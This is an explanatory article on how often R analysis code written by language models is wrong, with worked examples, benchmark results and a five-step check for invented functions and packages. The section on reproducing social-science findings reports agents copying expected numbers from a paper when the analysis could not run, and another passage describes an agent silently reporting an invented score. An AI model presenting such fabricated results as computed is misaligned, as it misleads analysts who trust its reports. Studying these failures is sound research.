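# Judging whether R data-analysis code written by language models can be trusted

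## What is R analysis code, and in what ways can it be wrong?

R is a programming language for statistics and graphics. Ross Ihaka and Robert Gentleman started it in the early 1990s at the University of Auckland to teach introductory statistics. Researchers and analysts now use it to clean data, compute summaries and fit models, and language models such as Claude and GPT write much of that code. When the code is wrong, R sometimes stops with an error message and sometimes runs to the end and prints a wrong number.

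A script is a text file of instructions that R carries out from top to bottom. Most R programs are "essentially ephemeral, written for a single piece of data analysis", according to *An Introduction to R* (2020), the manual from R Core Team, the group that maintains the language. Unlike the code in a web browser, which has millions of users who can report problems, an analysis script may run only a handful of times on one data set before the analyst copies its result into a report. If a fault does not stop the script, people have few later chances to notice it.

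### Reading a short R script

A data frame is R's table, with one column per variable and usually one row per observation. Here is an invented one, `visits`, with eight clinic visits from a drug trial. The `arm` column gives the treatment group.

| id | site | arm | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | drug | 10 |
| 2 | A | drug | 14 |
| 3 | A | placebo | 8 |
| 4 | B | drug | 20 |
| 5 | B | placebo | 12 |
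| 6 | B | placebo | 16 |
| 7 | C | drug | missing |
| 8 | C | placebo | 9 |

The task is to find the difference in mean score between drug and placebo at sites A and B. The three drug visits at those sites have scores of 10, 14 and 20, with a mean of 14.67. The placebo visits have scores of 8, 12 and 16, with a mean of 12. The difference, drug minus placebo, is 2.67. The missing score is from site C, so it does not affect this result. The 2.67 is a reference answer, meaning a result that someone has independently established as correct and can compare with a script's output.

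This script does the same calculation:

```r
library(dplyr)
visits <- read.csv("visits.csv")

means <- visits |>
  filter(site %in% c("A", "B")) |>
  group_by(arm) |>
  summarise(mean_score = mean(score))

means$mean_score[means$arm == "drug"] -
  means$mean_score[means$arm == "placebo"]
```

The first line loads a package, an add-on that contains ready-made functions. R Project's *What is R?* describes packages as the ordinary way to extend the language. A few come with R, and users install most of the others from CRAN, the main public archive. CRAN held 25,392 packages in mid-October 2026, according to R Observatory's *Packages* page. *Changes on CRAN*, a report in the R Journal, gives a figure of around 22,969 for the end of 2025. Nobody knows more than a small part of the archive, so a function name that a model has made up can easily look like a real one the reader hasn't seen before.

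A function is a named operation, such as `mean()`, which computes an average. The items in parentheses after its name are its arguments, many of which have names. In `mean(score, na.rm = TRUE)`, the argument `na.rm` makes R drop missing values before averaging. R marks a missing value as `NA`, for "not available". The arrow `<-` stores a result under a name, `c()` combines several values into one sequence, `==` tests whether two values are equal, and `%in%` tests whether a value belongs to a set.

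The package in the first line, dplyr, filters, groups, joins and summarises data frames. It is part of the tidyverse, a family of R packages. R Observatory lists 5,059 CRAN packages that depend on dplyr, more than on any other package. The tidyverse's *dplyr* overview presents the package's main functions as verbs. `filter()` keeps the rows that meet a condition, here the rows from sites A and B. `group_by()` puts the rows into groups, and `summarise()` reduces each group to a single row. The pipe, `|>`, passes the result on its left to the function on its right as the first argument, so `visits |> filter(...)` means the same as `filter(visits, ...)`. Readers can take the pipe to mean "then". Older code often uses `%>%` instead.

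After these steps `means` has two rows, one for each arm. In the last two lines, `$` selects one column of the data frame, and the square brackets pick the value for one arm. R subtracts the placebo mean from the drug mean and prints 2.666667.

### How a language model writes code

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, or in logarithms:

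log D(t₁ … tₘ) = Σᵢ log D(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where D is the model's distribution and the t's are tokens. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) draws attention to a consequence of this identity. The same model can predict text or generate it, although the two uses have different aims. A good predictor gives high probability to whatever people tend to write. A person who wants an analysis needs code that is correct for one particular table.

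A language model writes an R script as it writes any other text, by predicting likely next tokens. After `filter(site`, the tokens `==` and `%in%` are both likely because many existing scripts continue that way. Predicting a token doesn't involve running the code, opening the data or checking whether a function exists, so the model can produce a made-up function name as fluently as a real one if it resembles the names that real packages use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces such errors to the first stage of training, where they arise naturally from fitting the model to its training text. It argues that they persist because most mainstream evaluations give credit for a confident guess and none for admitting doubt. As a result, a doubtful line in a script usually looks just like the lines around it.

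Imitation is only part of how current models are trained. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes methods in which developers run a model's code during training and reward the model when the code passes tests. This makes correct code more likely, but the tests cover only the training tasks. When the model later writes a script for somebody's clinic data, no one has yet run that script. In *Chatbot-generated R Code* (2025), posted on the R-help mailing list for R users, Ebert gave the opinion that language models work very well for typical requests and less well for unusual ones. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with how the models are trained.

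Here, a chatbot is a language model that writes a script but does not run it. An agent writes code, runs it and uses the result to revise it, repeating this process until the agent itself determines when to stop. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) makes the same distinction in its test of six models on 40 statistical tasks in R, Python and Stata. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes the same loop in general software work, where agents explore a body of code, run tests and refine their changes.

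An agent that runs its code sees any error messages, but running the code doesn't tell it the right answer. The agent also may not have tested the code on the real data. To protect privacy, the guide for researchers in Dementia Researcher's *AI for Data Analysis* (2026) recommends that the AI write and test its code on dummy data and that the researcher then run it on the real data. Even an agent's code is then not tested on the real missing values and odd spellings until the researcher runs it.

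### Four questions about a script

One can ask four questions about any R script, in this order. Does the code parse? Does every name it uses exist? Does it run to the end? Does the result correctly answer the question asked?

Parsing is the step in which R checks that the text is grammatical code and converts it into an internal form, before it executes anything. This version of the script does not parse:

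```r
visits |>
  filter(site %in% c("A", "B") |>
  summarise(m = mean(score))
```

The second line opens two parentheses and closes only one, so R reaches the end of the file with an unfinished instruction and reports a syntax error. The R Language Definition's chapter *Parser* explains that when a user runs a file with `source()`, R parses the whole file before evaluating any of it. A missing parenthesis on line 200 therefore prevents line 1 from running. Code that parses can still fail when R evaluates it, and the chapter gives `2 + 2 <- 5` as an example.

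The next script is grammatical and reads well:

```r
visits |>
  filter(site %in% c("A", "B")) |>
  mean_difference(score, by = arm)
```

Neither R nor dplyr has a function called `mean_difference()`. R looks up a name only when it uses it, so the script runs until the third line, then stops with a "could not find function" error. A nonexistent package also stops a script with an error, and a misspelled column in a dplyr verb usually does too. Invented arguments are less predictable because some R functions ignore arguments they don't use. Whether the names exist is a separate question from whether the script runs, because one can check the names beforehand by comparing them with those in the installed packages.

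A script can use only real names and still break down on the data:

```r
visits |>
  filter(site %in% c("A", "B")) |>
  summarise(diff = mean(score) - arm)
```

The column `arm` contains the words "drug" and "placebo", and R stops because it cannot subtract a word from a number. A script that tries to read a file from the wrong folder also stops at this stage. Galiani and colleagues group scripts that finish but omit a requested result with scripts that do not run. This makes sense because anyone who looks for the missing result will notice its absence.

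Finally, a script may run and return everything requested:

```r
visits |>
  group_by(arm) |>
  summarise(m = mean(score, na.rm = TRUE))
```

R prints a mean of 14.67 for drug and 11.25 for placebo, a difference of 3.42. The script has no `filter()` line, so the placebo average includes the visit at site C. R gives no error because averaging all the sites is valid code, even though it isn't what the task called for. The argument `na.rm = TRUE` makes the mistake harder to see. Without it, the missing score at site C would have made the drug mean `NA`, and a reader would probably have wondered why site C was included.

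A script that does not run, or does not return every result asked for, is a loud failure. A script that runs without error and returns a wrong result is a silent failure. *Agnostics* (2025), a work on training models to program in many languages, divides bugs in much the same way, with categories ranging from mismatched parentheses and calls to nonexistent functions to programs that run and give wrong answers. One program can have several of these bugs at once. In practice, a loud failure often hides a silent one, and someone who fixes the loud failure and then sees a number may assume the whole script is now right.

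*Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses the term "silent semantic failure" for cases where a software agent submits a finished-looking code change in all five runs and is wrong every time. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) studied Python programs that fetch figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and distinguished syntactic validity, successful execution and statistical validity. Necula points out that a program can run without errors but return a believable wrong number, because it uses the total population when the question calls for the labour force, or nominal GDP when it calls for real GDP.

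The distinction matters because people and agents depend on error messages to know where to look. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool (an outside program the agent calls) returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure somewhat overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. Galiani and colleagues found a similar pattern in statistical code. Letting the model run and revise its script removed almost all loud failures but only about half of the silent ones.

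*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that the same generated code may appear correct in one programming language but contain hidden faults in another, and warned against taking the absence of an error as proof of correctness. R runs code with many kinds of faults without raising an error. *DARE* (2026) examined agents doing statistics in R and found that wrong numerical or statistical results were the most common kind of failure.

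### Errors and different readings of the question

We can call a result wrong only if we know what question it was meant to answer, and a request in ordinary English may leave that partly open. Suppose a script returns 5 for the `visits` task because its author, human or model, compared the arms within each site and then averaged the differences. The drug mean exceeds the placebo mean by 4 at site A (12 versus 8) and by 6 at site B (20 versus 14), so the average difference is 5.

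There is a good argument for doing it this way. Scores are higher at site B than at site A, and two of the three drug visits took place at A, while two of the three placebo visits took place at B. Pooling the sites therefore mixes the difference between sites into the difference between treatments, which lowers the drug's apparent effect from 5 to 2.67. Many statisticians would prefer 5 as an estimate of the drug's effect. But the task was to find a difference between two means, and its plainest reading is to pool the visits from both sites, average each arm and subtract.

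The script without a filter returned 3.42 because it included site C, which no reading of "at sites A and B" allows. A useful test for telling an error from a defensible choice is whether somebody could state a reading of the request that makes the number right, and whether the request left that reading open. By this test, 5 is a defensible choice and 3.42 is an error. The test can't be applied by looking at the code alone. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) observes that ordinary R scripts that join two tables contain no explicit definition of what the correct output should look like.

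Necula ran into this problem by accident when the first version of the benchmark, a set of 30 tasks with known answers, required rankings and units in a form that the instructions didn't specify. The scoring code marked programs wrong for labelling countries with the key "geo" instead of "code", or for giving a unit as Eurostat's abbreviation instead of "million euro", even when the data set, order and figures all matched the reference answer. Necula kept that run, wrote out the requirements in full and repeated the experiment. The vague instructions had lowered the model's measured accuracy by 23.4 percentage points when it received a description of the data and feedback on failed attempts.

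Those were differences of labelling, which are easy to recognise once someone looks. A different analytical choice is harder to spot because it changes the number itself, and a reader can't tell from the 5 alone which choice produced it. The solution is to settle on one interpretation of the request before anyone writes code. For `visits`, the full request is to take all visits at sites A and B together, compute the mean score in each arm, and subtract the placebo mean from the drug mean. Under that wording, scripts that return 5 or −2.67 are also wrong.

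## How often is the code wrong, and how much of that is silent?

When a task has one agreed answer, researchers can give it to many models, run the code and count the wrong results. Agents' average failure rates range from 3% to 68% across tests, mainly because some tasks are much harder than others. But in every test that separates loud failures from silent ones, most of an agent's failures are silent.

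### Common statistical tasks

Galiani and colleagues tested the six models, both as chatbots and as agents, on 40 tasks from statistics and econometrics, the branch of statistics that deals with economic data. The test covered R, Python and the commercial program Stata. Some prompts contained only the task, and others added an example of related code.

The chatbots succeeded 84% of the time and the agents 97%. Most of this gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script, without giving it all of an agent's freedom. The example code and the programming language mattered more for chatbots than for agents, and the six models had more similar success rates when they worked as agents. The choice of model therefore matters less when the model can run R, at least for tasks like these. Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much as chatbot runs, but each additional correct answer cost an extra $0.02 to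 $1.13, depending on the model, which is little compared with the cost of an analyst's time.

These percentages give a rough estimate of how many failures were silent, because the agent removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. Out of every 100 scripts, the chatbot had 16 failures and the agent had 3. If 6 of the chatbot's failures were silent and 10 were loud, removing half of the silent ones and all the loud ones leaves 3. If 4 were silent and 12 were loud, the agent would still have 3 failures if it had 2 silent ones and 1 loud one. So a chatbot produced roughly 4 to 6 silent failures per 100 scripts, and an agent 2 or 3.

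When a script runs and returns every result the analyst asked for, the chance that a result is wrong is, on these estimates, about 5% to 7% if a chatbot wrote the script and 2% to 3% if an agent did. Running the script exposes most of a chatbot's failures but very few of an agent's, because the agent has already run the script and repaired what broke.

An earlier version of the working paper covered only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In that version, Galiani and colleagues reported that the agent raised success from 79% to 97%. *AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank blog post by Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), quotes these older figures and adds that every remaining failure was silent. With six models, Galiani and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures were silent.

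Singh and colleagues also tested agents on the coding assessment that their team uses to hire research assistants, and the agents scored between 77% and 81%. The team found the code complex and the reasons for the agents' analytical decisions unclear.

Winberg and colleagues tested an older model, ChatGPT-4.0 Pro, in a January 2026 article in *Health Economics Review*. The Data Copywriter's *ChatGPT's coding accuracy in Python, R, and Stata* (2026) describes the design. The researchers had the model write analyses in Python, Stata and R using three causal inference methods, which estimate the effect of a treatment or policy: difference-in-differences, inverse probability of treatment weighting and regression discontinuity. The problems and reference code came from a textbook, *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*. The researchers gave the model feedback as it worked, and a fourth researcher repeated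 all the tasks to see whether the outcome depended on the user.

The outcomes in the 2026 article on ChatGPT-4.0 Pro included accuracy and an error rate, which was the number of error outputs divided by the number of prompts. The error rate counts only failures that produce an error message. Current agents repair most of these errors themselves, so the rate is a poor guide to the tools analysts use now.

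### Tasks that need specialised packages

A chatbot that never runs its code can get 84% of Galiani and colleagues' tasks right, which suggests that models are good at using the functions those tasks require. Many CRAN packages are much more specialized. RStatBench, the set of 100 R tasks in *DARE*, tests whether agents can do analyses that depend on such packages.

To build it, the researchers ran example scripts for functions in CRAN packages to get reference answers. They then had language models write a request for each analysis, usually without naming the package or function, and checked the requests by hand. Ten models worked on all the tasks as agents, with up to 20 steps each. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.5, and stronger models have come out since.

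Each model attempted the tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent received only the request and the data. In the other, a search tool also gave it documentation for three functions, from a collection of 8,191, that seemed to suit the request. Mean accuracy was 31.8% without the documentation (ranging from 16% to 49% across models) and 62.2% with it (52% to 72%). With documentation, the agents also needed fewer steps, 6.5 on average instead of 9.7, and the average cost of a task fell from about 7 cents to 4.5 cents.

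The researchers classified the outcome of every run. There were 1,000 runs in each condition, ten models times 100 tasks.

| Outcome | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 318 | 622 |
| Did not finish | 173 | 35 |
| Left out a requested result | 19 | 13 |
| Wrong numerical or statistical value | 358 | 209 |
| Wrong count, shape or selection | 113 | 113 |
| Wrong category or identifier | 14 | 5 |
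| Wrong method, target or extraction | 5 | 3 |

Documentation cut loud failures, in which the run did not finish or left out a result, by three quarters, from 192 to 48. It cut silent failures, in which the agent finished but reported something wrong, by only one third, from 490 to 330. Silent failures, which are harder to notice, therefore rose from 72% of all failures to 87%. Galiani and colleagues also found that letting models run their code removed a larger share of loud failures than of silent ones.

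When an agent in RStatBench returned everything requested, its answer was wrong 61% of the time without documentation and 35% of the time with it. On the tasks of Galiani and colleagues, agents' complete answers were wrong 2% or 3% of the time. How much trust a complete, confident answer deserves can therefore vary greatly with how unusual the analysis is.

The number of runs with wrong counts, shapes or selections was 113 both with and without documentation, although the individual runs may have changed. A likely reason is that documentation explains how to call a function, while a wrong count often comes from including the wrong rows or reading the wrong part of the output. Documentation must also have made 29 correct runs wrong, because it corrected 333 wrong runs but the total number of wrong runs fell by only 304.

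One task shows how this kind of silent failure happens. The data come from a laboratory experiment that measures how strongly each stretch of DNA switches genes on. For each DNA fragment, the table gives a start position, an end position, a DNA count and an RNA count. The request was to keep fragments of 150 to 600 base pairs with a DNA count of at least 5, estimate "regulatory scores", and print the first score for the first region. The reference answer is −0.2185.

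With documentation, the agent used `sharpr2()`, a function from a package made for this type of experiment. It first looked for the scores in the wrong part of the output and found nothing. It then examined how the output was organised and printed −0.2185472.

Without documentation, the agent filtered the rows itself and invented a simple score, the logarithm of the RNA count over the DNA count, with 1 added to each. The first fragment has an RNA count of 7.8 and a DNA count of 10.2, so the calculation was:

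log₂((7.8 + 1) / (10.2 + 1)) = −0.348

The agent stored this under the name `est_a`, which the request had used for the scores, and reported it as the answer. The formula is plausible because it resembles the proper method, which starts from a similar ratio but calculates the score at each position from all the fragments that cover it. The simpler version is valid R code, so it raised no error, and −0.348 is a believable value beside −0.219. The agent's final message did say that it had calculated a log ratio, though, which a specialist in these experiments might have questioned.

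In that case the agent lacked information. In another task, all ten models received the correct documentation and still failed. They had the right function but did not turn the request into the right settings, so they reported measures of fit from a statistical model set up differently from the one requested.

### Why 97% and 62% can both be right

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, because GPT-5.6 Luna was tested in both. In the earlier version of the study by Galiani and colleagues, Luna and one other model had a combined score of 97% when run as agents. If the two models counted equally, Luna scored at least about 93%. In RStatBench, no model scored above 72%, even with documentation.

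The subject area doesn't explain it either. Agents with documentation got 56% of the econometrics and social statistics tasks in RStatBench right, which is below their overall average. They did best in biostatistics and epidemiology, where accuracy rose from 31% to 75%.

A better explanation is that RStatBench asks for specialised functions and usually hides their names. An economist who wants an ordinary regression can expect results closer to those of Galiani and colleagues. Someone who needs a rarely used package for one type of genetic experiment can expect closer to 62%, or 32% if the agent doesn't have the documentation.

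Scoring probably accounts for part of the gap too. RStatBench counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference, allowing for rounding. One of its sample tasks is to run independent component analysis, a method that separates mixed signals, and report the first value of each of two components. The method doesn't fix the sign or order of the components, so another package could return the first value as −0.504 instead of 0.504. Both would be valid, but only one matches the reference. The version of this request for beginners doesn't name the method.

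Another task asked whether two samples came from the same distribution and specified a test. Without documentation, one agent used a more general test and got a p-value of 0.0015. With documentation, it used the requested test and got 0.001. The first answer doesn't follow the instructions, but most readers would draw the same conclusion from both. Some of the 378 wrong runs may therefore be harmless, although the researchers don't report how many. Such runs cannot account for most of the gap. In a third task, the agent without documentation reported an interval from −136.90 to 435.12, while the reference interval was −34.41 to 170.38.

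### Running R code that already works

In a third measurement, the agents did not choose the method. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to report particular results, such as a regression coefficient. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks, 136 of them in R. For all but ten tasks, the researchers had run the code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time. In the other ten, data or code were missing and the right answer was to say so.

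The agents had to install packages, repair file paths that pointed to somebody else's computer, run the scripts and find the right number in the output. They did not have to design an analysis. Averaged over three runs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code got 91.9% of the R tasks right with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's agent Codex got 69.1% with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Claude Code, the more capable agent, finished every R task but got 8.1% of them wrong, so all of its errors were silent. Codex failed to finish 9.6% of the R tasks, often because it could not deal with a missing package or a fixed file path, and gave wrong answers to another 21.3%, so about two thirds of its failures were silent.

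Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents the published paper along with the code. Accuracy over all 221 tasks rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex. On the ten impossible tasks, accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% for Claude Code and from 100% to 90% for Codex. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. Ten tasks are a small sample, but this silent failure is serious because the reported number looks like a successful check even though it did not come from the data. An analyst who tells an agent what result to expect gives it the same chance to copy the answer.

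### From one task to a whole analysis

A real analysis consists of many steps. The analyst reads the files, recodes variables, joins tables, drops some rows, fits a model and extracts the estimates, and a fault in any of these steps can spoil the final number. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is *pⁿ*. For ten steps that are each right with probability 0.97:

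0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

If each step of a ten-step analysis is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, about 74% of analyses would be free of errors, and about one in four would contain at least one. If each step is right 84% of the time, only 17% would be free of errors. For 95% of ten-step analyses to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Galiani and colleagues measured the 97% on whole tasks, some of which may contain several steps, so the 74% figure describes a project made of ten such tasks better than it describes ten lines of code.

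Steps are independent if an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real errors often aren't independent. A model that misunderstands which patients belong in the study, for example, may apply the wrong definition in every step. Errors then cluster in the same analyses, which leaves more of the others free of errors. With ten steps that each have a 3% chance of error, between 70% and 97% of analyses must be entirely right, however the errors are related. The share is 97% if all ten steps always fail together, and 70% if no analysis contains more than one error, because the ten 3% chances then add up to 30%.

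Alizadeh and colleagues counted a paper as reproduced only if the agent got all of its tasks right, so their results allow a rough check of whether errors cluster within papers. Papers had about four tasks on average. If errors were independent, Claude Code's 93.4% accuracy on single tasks would lead it to reproduce about 76% of papers, and it reproduced 78%. Codex's 62.1% accuracy would lead it to reproduce about 14%, but it reproduced 35.8%. Both predictions are a little too low because the number of tasks varied between papers. Even so, Codex's errors were probably clustered, as one would expect if an agent sometimes cannot get a paper's code to run and so fails several tasks at once. Claude Code's errors were spread out almost as independence predicts. Among the 36 papers that used only R, Claude Code fully reproduced 75% and Codex 41.7%.

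### How often researchers make coding errors

People write faulty analysis code too. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, re-examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. More than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible, meaning other researchers could obtain the same results from the authors' materials. Singh and colleagues report that the audit still found substantive coding errors in 26 of the articles (24%), including duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables and models that differed from the ones the papers described. Code with such errors can run without failing and give the same wrong result every time.

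Researchers' code also fails visibly. Singh and colleagues report that only one in five of the data and code packages the World Bank's team checks reproduces its results as submitted. At the American Economic Association, 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts needed no changes to their packages, though some of the requested changes may have been to documentation rather than code.

The 24% and the agent's 3% aren't directly comparable, because the first counts whole articles and the second counts single tasks. The formula for compounding puts them on a more similar scale. If an article consisted of ten independent steps, an error rate of 2.7% per step would produce errors in 24% of articles. With fifty steps, the rate would be about 0.5% per step. Nobody knows the right number of steps, and the auditors may have missed some errors, so we can't tell from these figures whether agents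 or researchers are more accurate. But the figures make it plausible that an agent's error rate on familiar tasks is similar to the rate per step in published articles, or somewhat higher.

Error estimates for code written by people also depend on who checks it and what they count. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model re-run the calculations in 4,452 published packages from five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may come from a coding error, a misprint in a table or a newer software version, so this is not an error rate for code.

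*The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine examined 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026, and found at least one grave error in one paper in ten (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). The same passage describes a check of 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents, in which an AI verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. The agents did the research as well as the code, so the errors include faults of design and interpretation. *The Economist* warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. Refine combined several AI models with a human reviewer, while an AI verifier checked the agents' papers, and leading journals had already accepted all the papers in the human sample.

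## How are broken syntax and invented functions caught before the code runs?

R stops with an error when it meets broken syntax or a function that doesn't exist, so running a script exposes most of these faults. Checking for them first is still worthwhile, because a script may run for an hour or overwrite a file before it reaches the bad line, and some inventions cause no error. An attacker may also have registered the name of a package that the model made up, so installing it can put malware on the analyst's computer.

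### Why models make these mistakes

One likely cause is that models learn from much less R than Python. Zhao and Fard (2024), in *Do Current Language Models Support Code Intelligence for R Programming Language?*, found about ten times as many GitHub projects in Python, Java or JavaScript as in R. They also tested small models on a standard set of short programming problems in Python and R. StarCoder2-7B solved 28.9% on its first try in Python and 19.7% in R. With ten tries per problem, it solved 66.5% in Python and 35.4% in R. Current models are far stronger, and the problems were not data analyses, so the gap today may be much smaller.

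*DARE* attributes invented function names and wrong settings in R code to the same imbalance in training code, and adds that agents may write Python even when R has a more suitable method. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two languages can't separate the effect of the amount of training code from the effects of other differences between them.

A model that writes Python better than R may use Python syntax in R code. To test whether `x` lies between 0 and 10, a Python programmer can write `0 < x < 10`. R doesn't allow chained comparisons and reports a syntax error at the second `<`. The R version is `0 < x & x < 10`. `x += 1` adds 1 to `x` in Python but is a syntax error in R.

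Other Python habits produce code that R can parse but that fails when it runs. In pandas, Python's main package for tables, `visits.groupby("arm")` groups the table `visits` by treatment. R allows dots inside names, so it reads `visits.groupby` as the name of a function, which it can't find.

R also has two common styles, the tidyverse and base R, which uses only the functions that come with the language. Zhao and Fard warn that models may mix the two. For example, `visits |> group_by(arm) |> mean(score)` looks reasonable, but it passes a whole table to base R's `mean()`, which takes a column, so the result is `NA` with a warning.

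A model trained on old documentation can write code that was correct for an earlier version of a package but fails on the installed one. For example, a function in lintr, a package that checks R code for faults, once took an argument called `interpret_glue`. The package's developers, r-lib, first discouraged the argument's use and then withdrew it in favour of `interpret_extensions`. An older copy of the function's help page, lintr's *object_usage_linter*, still shows the old argument.

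Models also assemble new names from familiar parts. The tidyverse package stringr has functions called `str_detect()`, `str_replace()` and `str_remove()`, so `str_contains()` sounds as if it belongs there too. That function doesn't exist in stringr, although the CRAN package sjmisc has one with the same name. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recommends `securehashlib`, an invented name resembling Python's real `hashlib` module, for storing passwords.

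*Unreliable in Practice?* examined 86,726 pieces of generated code that had failed to compile or run, and found that even the largest models often made simple errors. The types of error varied strongly between languages, which is a good reason to check R code with tools made for R.

### A five-step check

Suppose a model has written this script and saved it as `analysis.R`:

```r
library(dplyr)
library(visit_tools)
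visits <- read.csv("visits.csv")
visits |>
  filter(0 < score < 30) |>
  mean_difference(score, by = arm)
sd(visits$score, na.rn = TRUE)
mean(visits$score, na.rn = TRUE)
```

The code contains a chained comparison, an invented package (`visit_tools`), an invented function, and the argument `na.rm` misspelled twice as `na.rn`. The package name is safe to print because R doesn't allow underscores in package names, so nobody can register it.

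The first step is to parse the file:

```r
code <- parse("analysis.R", keep.source = TRUE)
#> analysis.R:5:20: unexpected '<'
```

R Documentation's *Parse R Expressions* explains that `parse()` parses a script without running it. If there is a syntax error, the error message gives its line and position within that line. R reports only the first syntax error, so the reviewer has to fix it and parse the file again until no error remains.

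Fixing the syntax can introduce an error that R doesn't report. For example, changing the condition to `(0 < score) < 30` makes it parse, but R then evaluates `0 < score`, treats the resulting `TRUE` or `FALSE` as 1 or 0, and compares that with 30. Both 1 and 0 are less than 30, so `filter()` keeps every visit that has a score, even a score of 45. The correct condition is `0 < score & score < 30`.

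Parsing can also reject good code if the installed version of R is old. The pipe `|>`, for instance, requires R 4.1 or later.

Once the file parses, the second step is to list its packages and look them up:

```r
tok  <- subset(getParseData(code), terminal)
i    <- which(tok$text %in% c("library", "require"))
pkgs <- unique(c(tok$text[i + 2],
                 tok$text[tok$token == "SYMBOL_PACKAGE"]))

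known <- c(rownames(available.packages()),
           rownames(installed.packages(priority = "base")))
setdiff(pkgs, known)
#> "visit_tools"
```

`getParseData()` returns a table that labels every word and symbol in the script. The next two commands collect the names inside `library()` and `require()`, and any before a double colon, as in `dplyr::filter()`, which tells R to take `filter()` from dplyr. The last command prints the names that are neither on CRAN nor among the packages that come with R.

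The list needs to include the packages that come with R because some of them, such as stats and utils, are not on CRAN. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier research had looked up Python names only in the public archive, and so counted Python's built-in modules as inventions. This raised the measured rate of invention by up to 9.4 percentage points.

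A name that this step prints may still belong to a real package. The package may be on GitHub or on Bioconductor, the main archive for R packages in genomics, or CRAN may have withdrawn it. `BiocManager::available()` lists the packages on Bioconductor. The code also misses packages that a script loads in less common ways, such as through a variable that holds the package's name. lintr's *missing package linter* is quicker, but it only checks whether a package is installed on the analyst's computer, so it gives the same warning for an invented package as for a real one that isn't installed.

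One should resolve any unknown package before going further, because the next step loads packages, and loading a package can run code in it. Here the analyst deletes the second line of the script. The third step is to find out where each function comes from:

```r
library(dplyr)
calls <- unique(tok$text[tok$token == "SYMBOL_FUNCTION_CALL"])
sapply(calls, find, mode = "function")
#> $filter
#> "package:dplyr" "package:stats"
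#> $mean_difference
#> character(0)
```

The output, shortened here, names every loaded package that has a function called `filter()`, in the order R searches them. The result `character(0)` means no loaded package has a function called `mean_difference()`. A function that the script defines also produces this result, so the analyst has to look for a definition before concluding that the function is invented. The list omits functions that appear without parentheses, such as `averge` in `sapply(x, averge)`.

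If the script names a function's package with a double colon, lintr's *namespace linter* checks that the package exports the function, meaning that it makes the function available to users. For `stats::ssd()`, a misspelling of `stats::sd()`, the linter warns that stats does not export `ssd`. This linter, too, loads the packages it checks.

The fourth step is to compare the arguments in each call with the ones the function accepts:

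```r
names(formals(sd))
#> "x" "na.rm"

match.call(sd, quote(sd(visits$score, na.rn = TRUE)))
#> unused argument (na.rn = TRUE)
```

`formals()` lists a function's arguments. `match.call()` checks the arguments in a call against that list without running the function, and it fails on a call to `sd()` that includes `na.rn` because `sd()` has no argument with that name. *DARE* counted errors of this kind when agents ran R code. In 1,000 runs, there were 38 without documentation and 13 with it. Those counts include only the arguments that R rejected.

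Requiring argument names to exactly match those in a function's definition can also raise false alarms, because R accepts shortened names. For example, `sd(x, na = TRUE)` works because `na` can only stand for `na.rm`.

The fifth step looks for any other undefined names with codetools, a package that normally comes with R. It checks functions, so the first two lines below place the script inside a function without running it:

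```r
f <- function() NULL
body(f) <- as.call(c(as.name("{"), as.list(code)))
codetools::checkUsage(f)
#> no visible global function definition for 'mean_difference'
#> no visible binding for global variable 'score'
#> no visible binding for global variable 'arm'
#> possible error in 'sd(visits$score, na.rn = TRUE)':
#>   unused argument (na.rn = TRUE)
```

codetools finds the invented function and the misspelled argument in `sd()` again, so an analyst in a hurry could go straight from the second step to the fifth. But it also warns about `score` and `arm`, which are real columns. dplyr lets users refer to columns by their bare names, and codetools has no way of knowing which columns the file contains. It would give the same warning for `scroe`.

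People who write R packages often run into these warnings. In the forum thread *devtools::check giving error on dplyr column names*, the suggested fix is to replace `score` with `.data$score`, which makes dplyr raise an error if the table has no such column. With a bare name, dplyr looks for a column first and then for any other object with that name, so a misspelled column could match an object left over from earlier work. For a short script, it is easier to print the real column names with `names(read.csv("visits.csv", nrows = 1))` and compare them by eye with those in the code.

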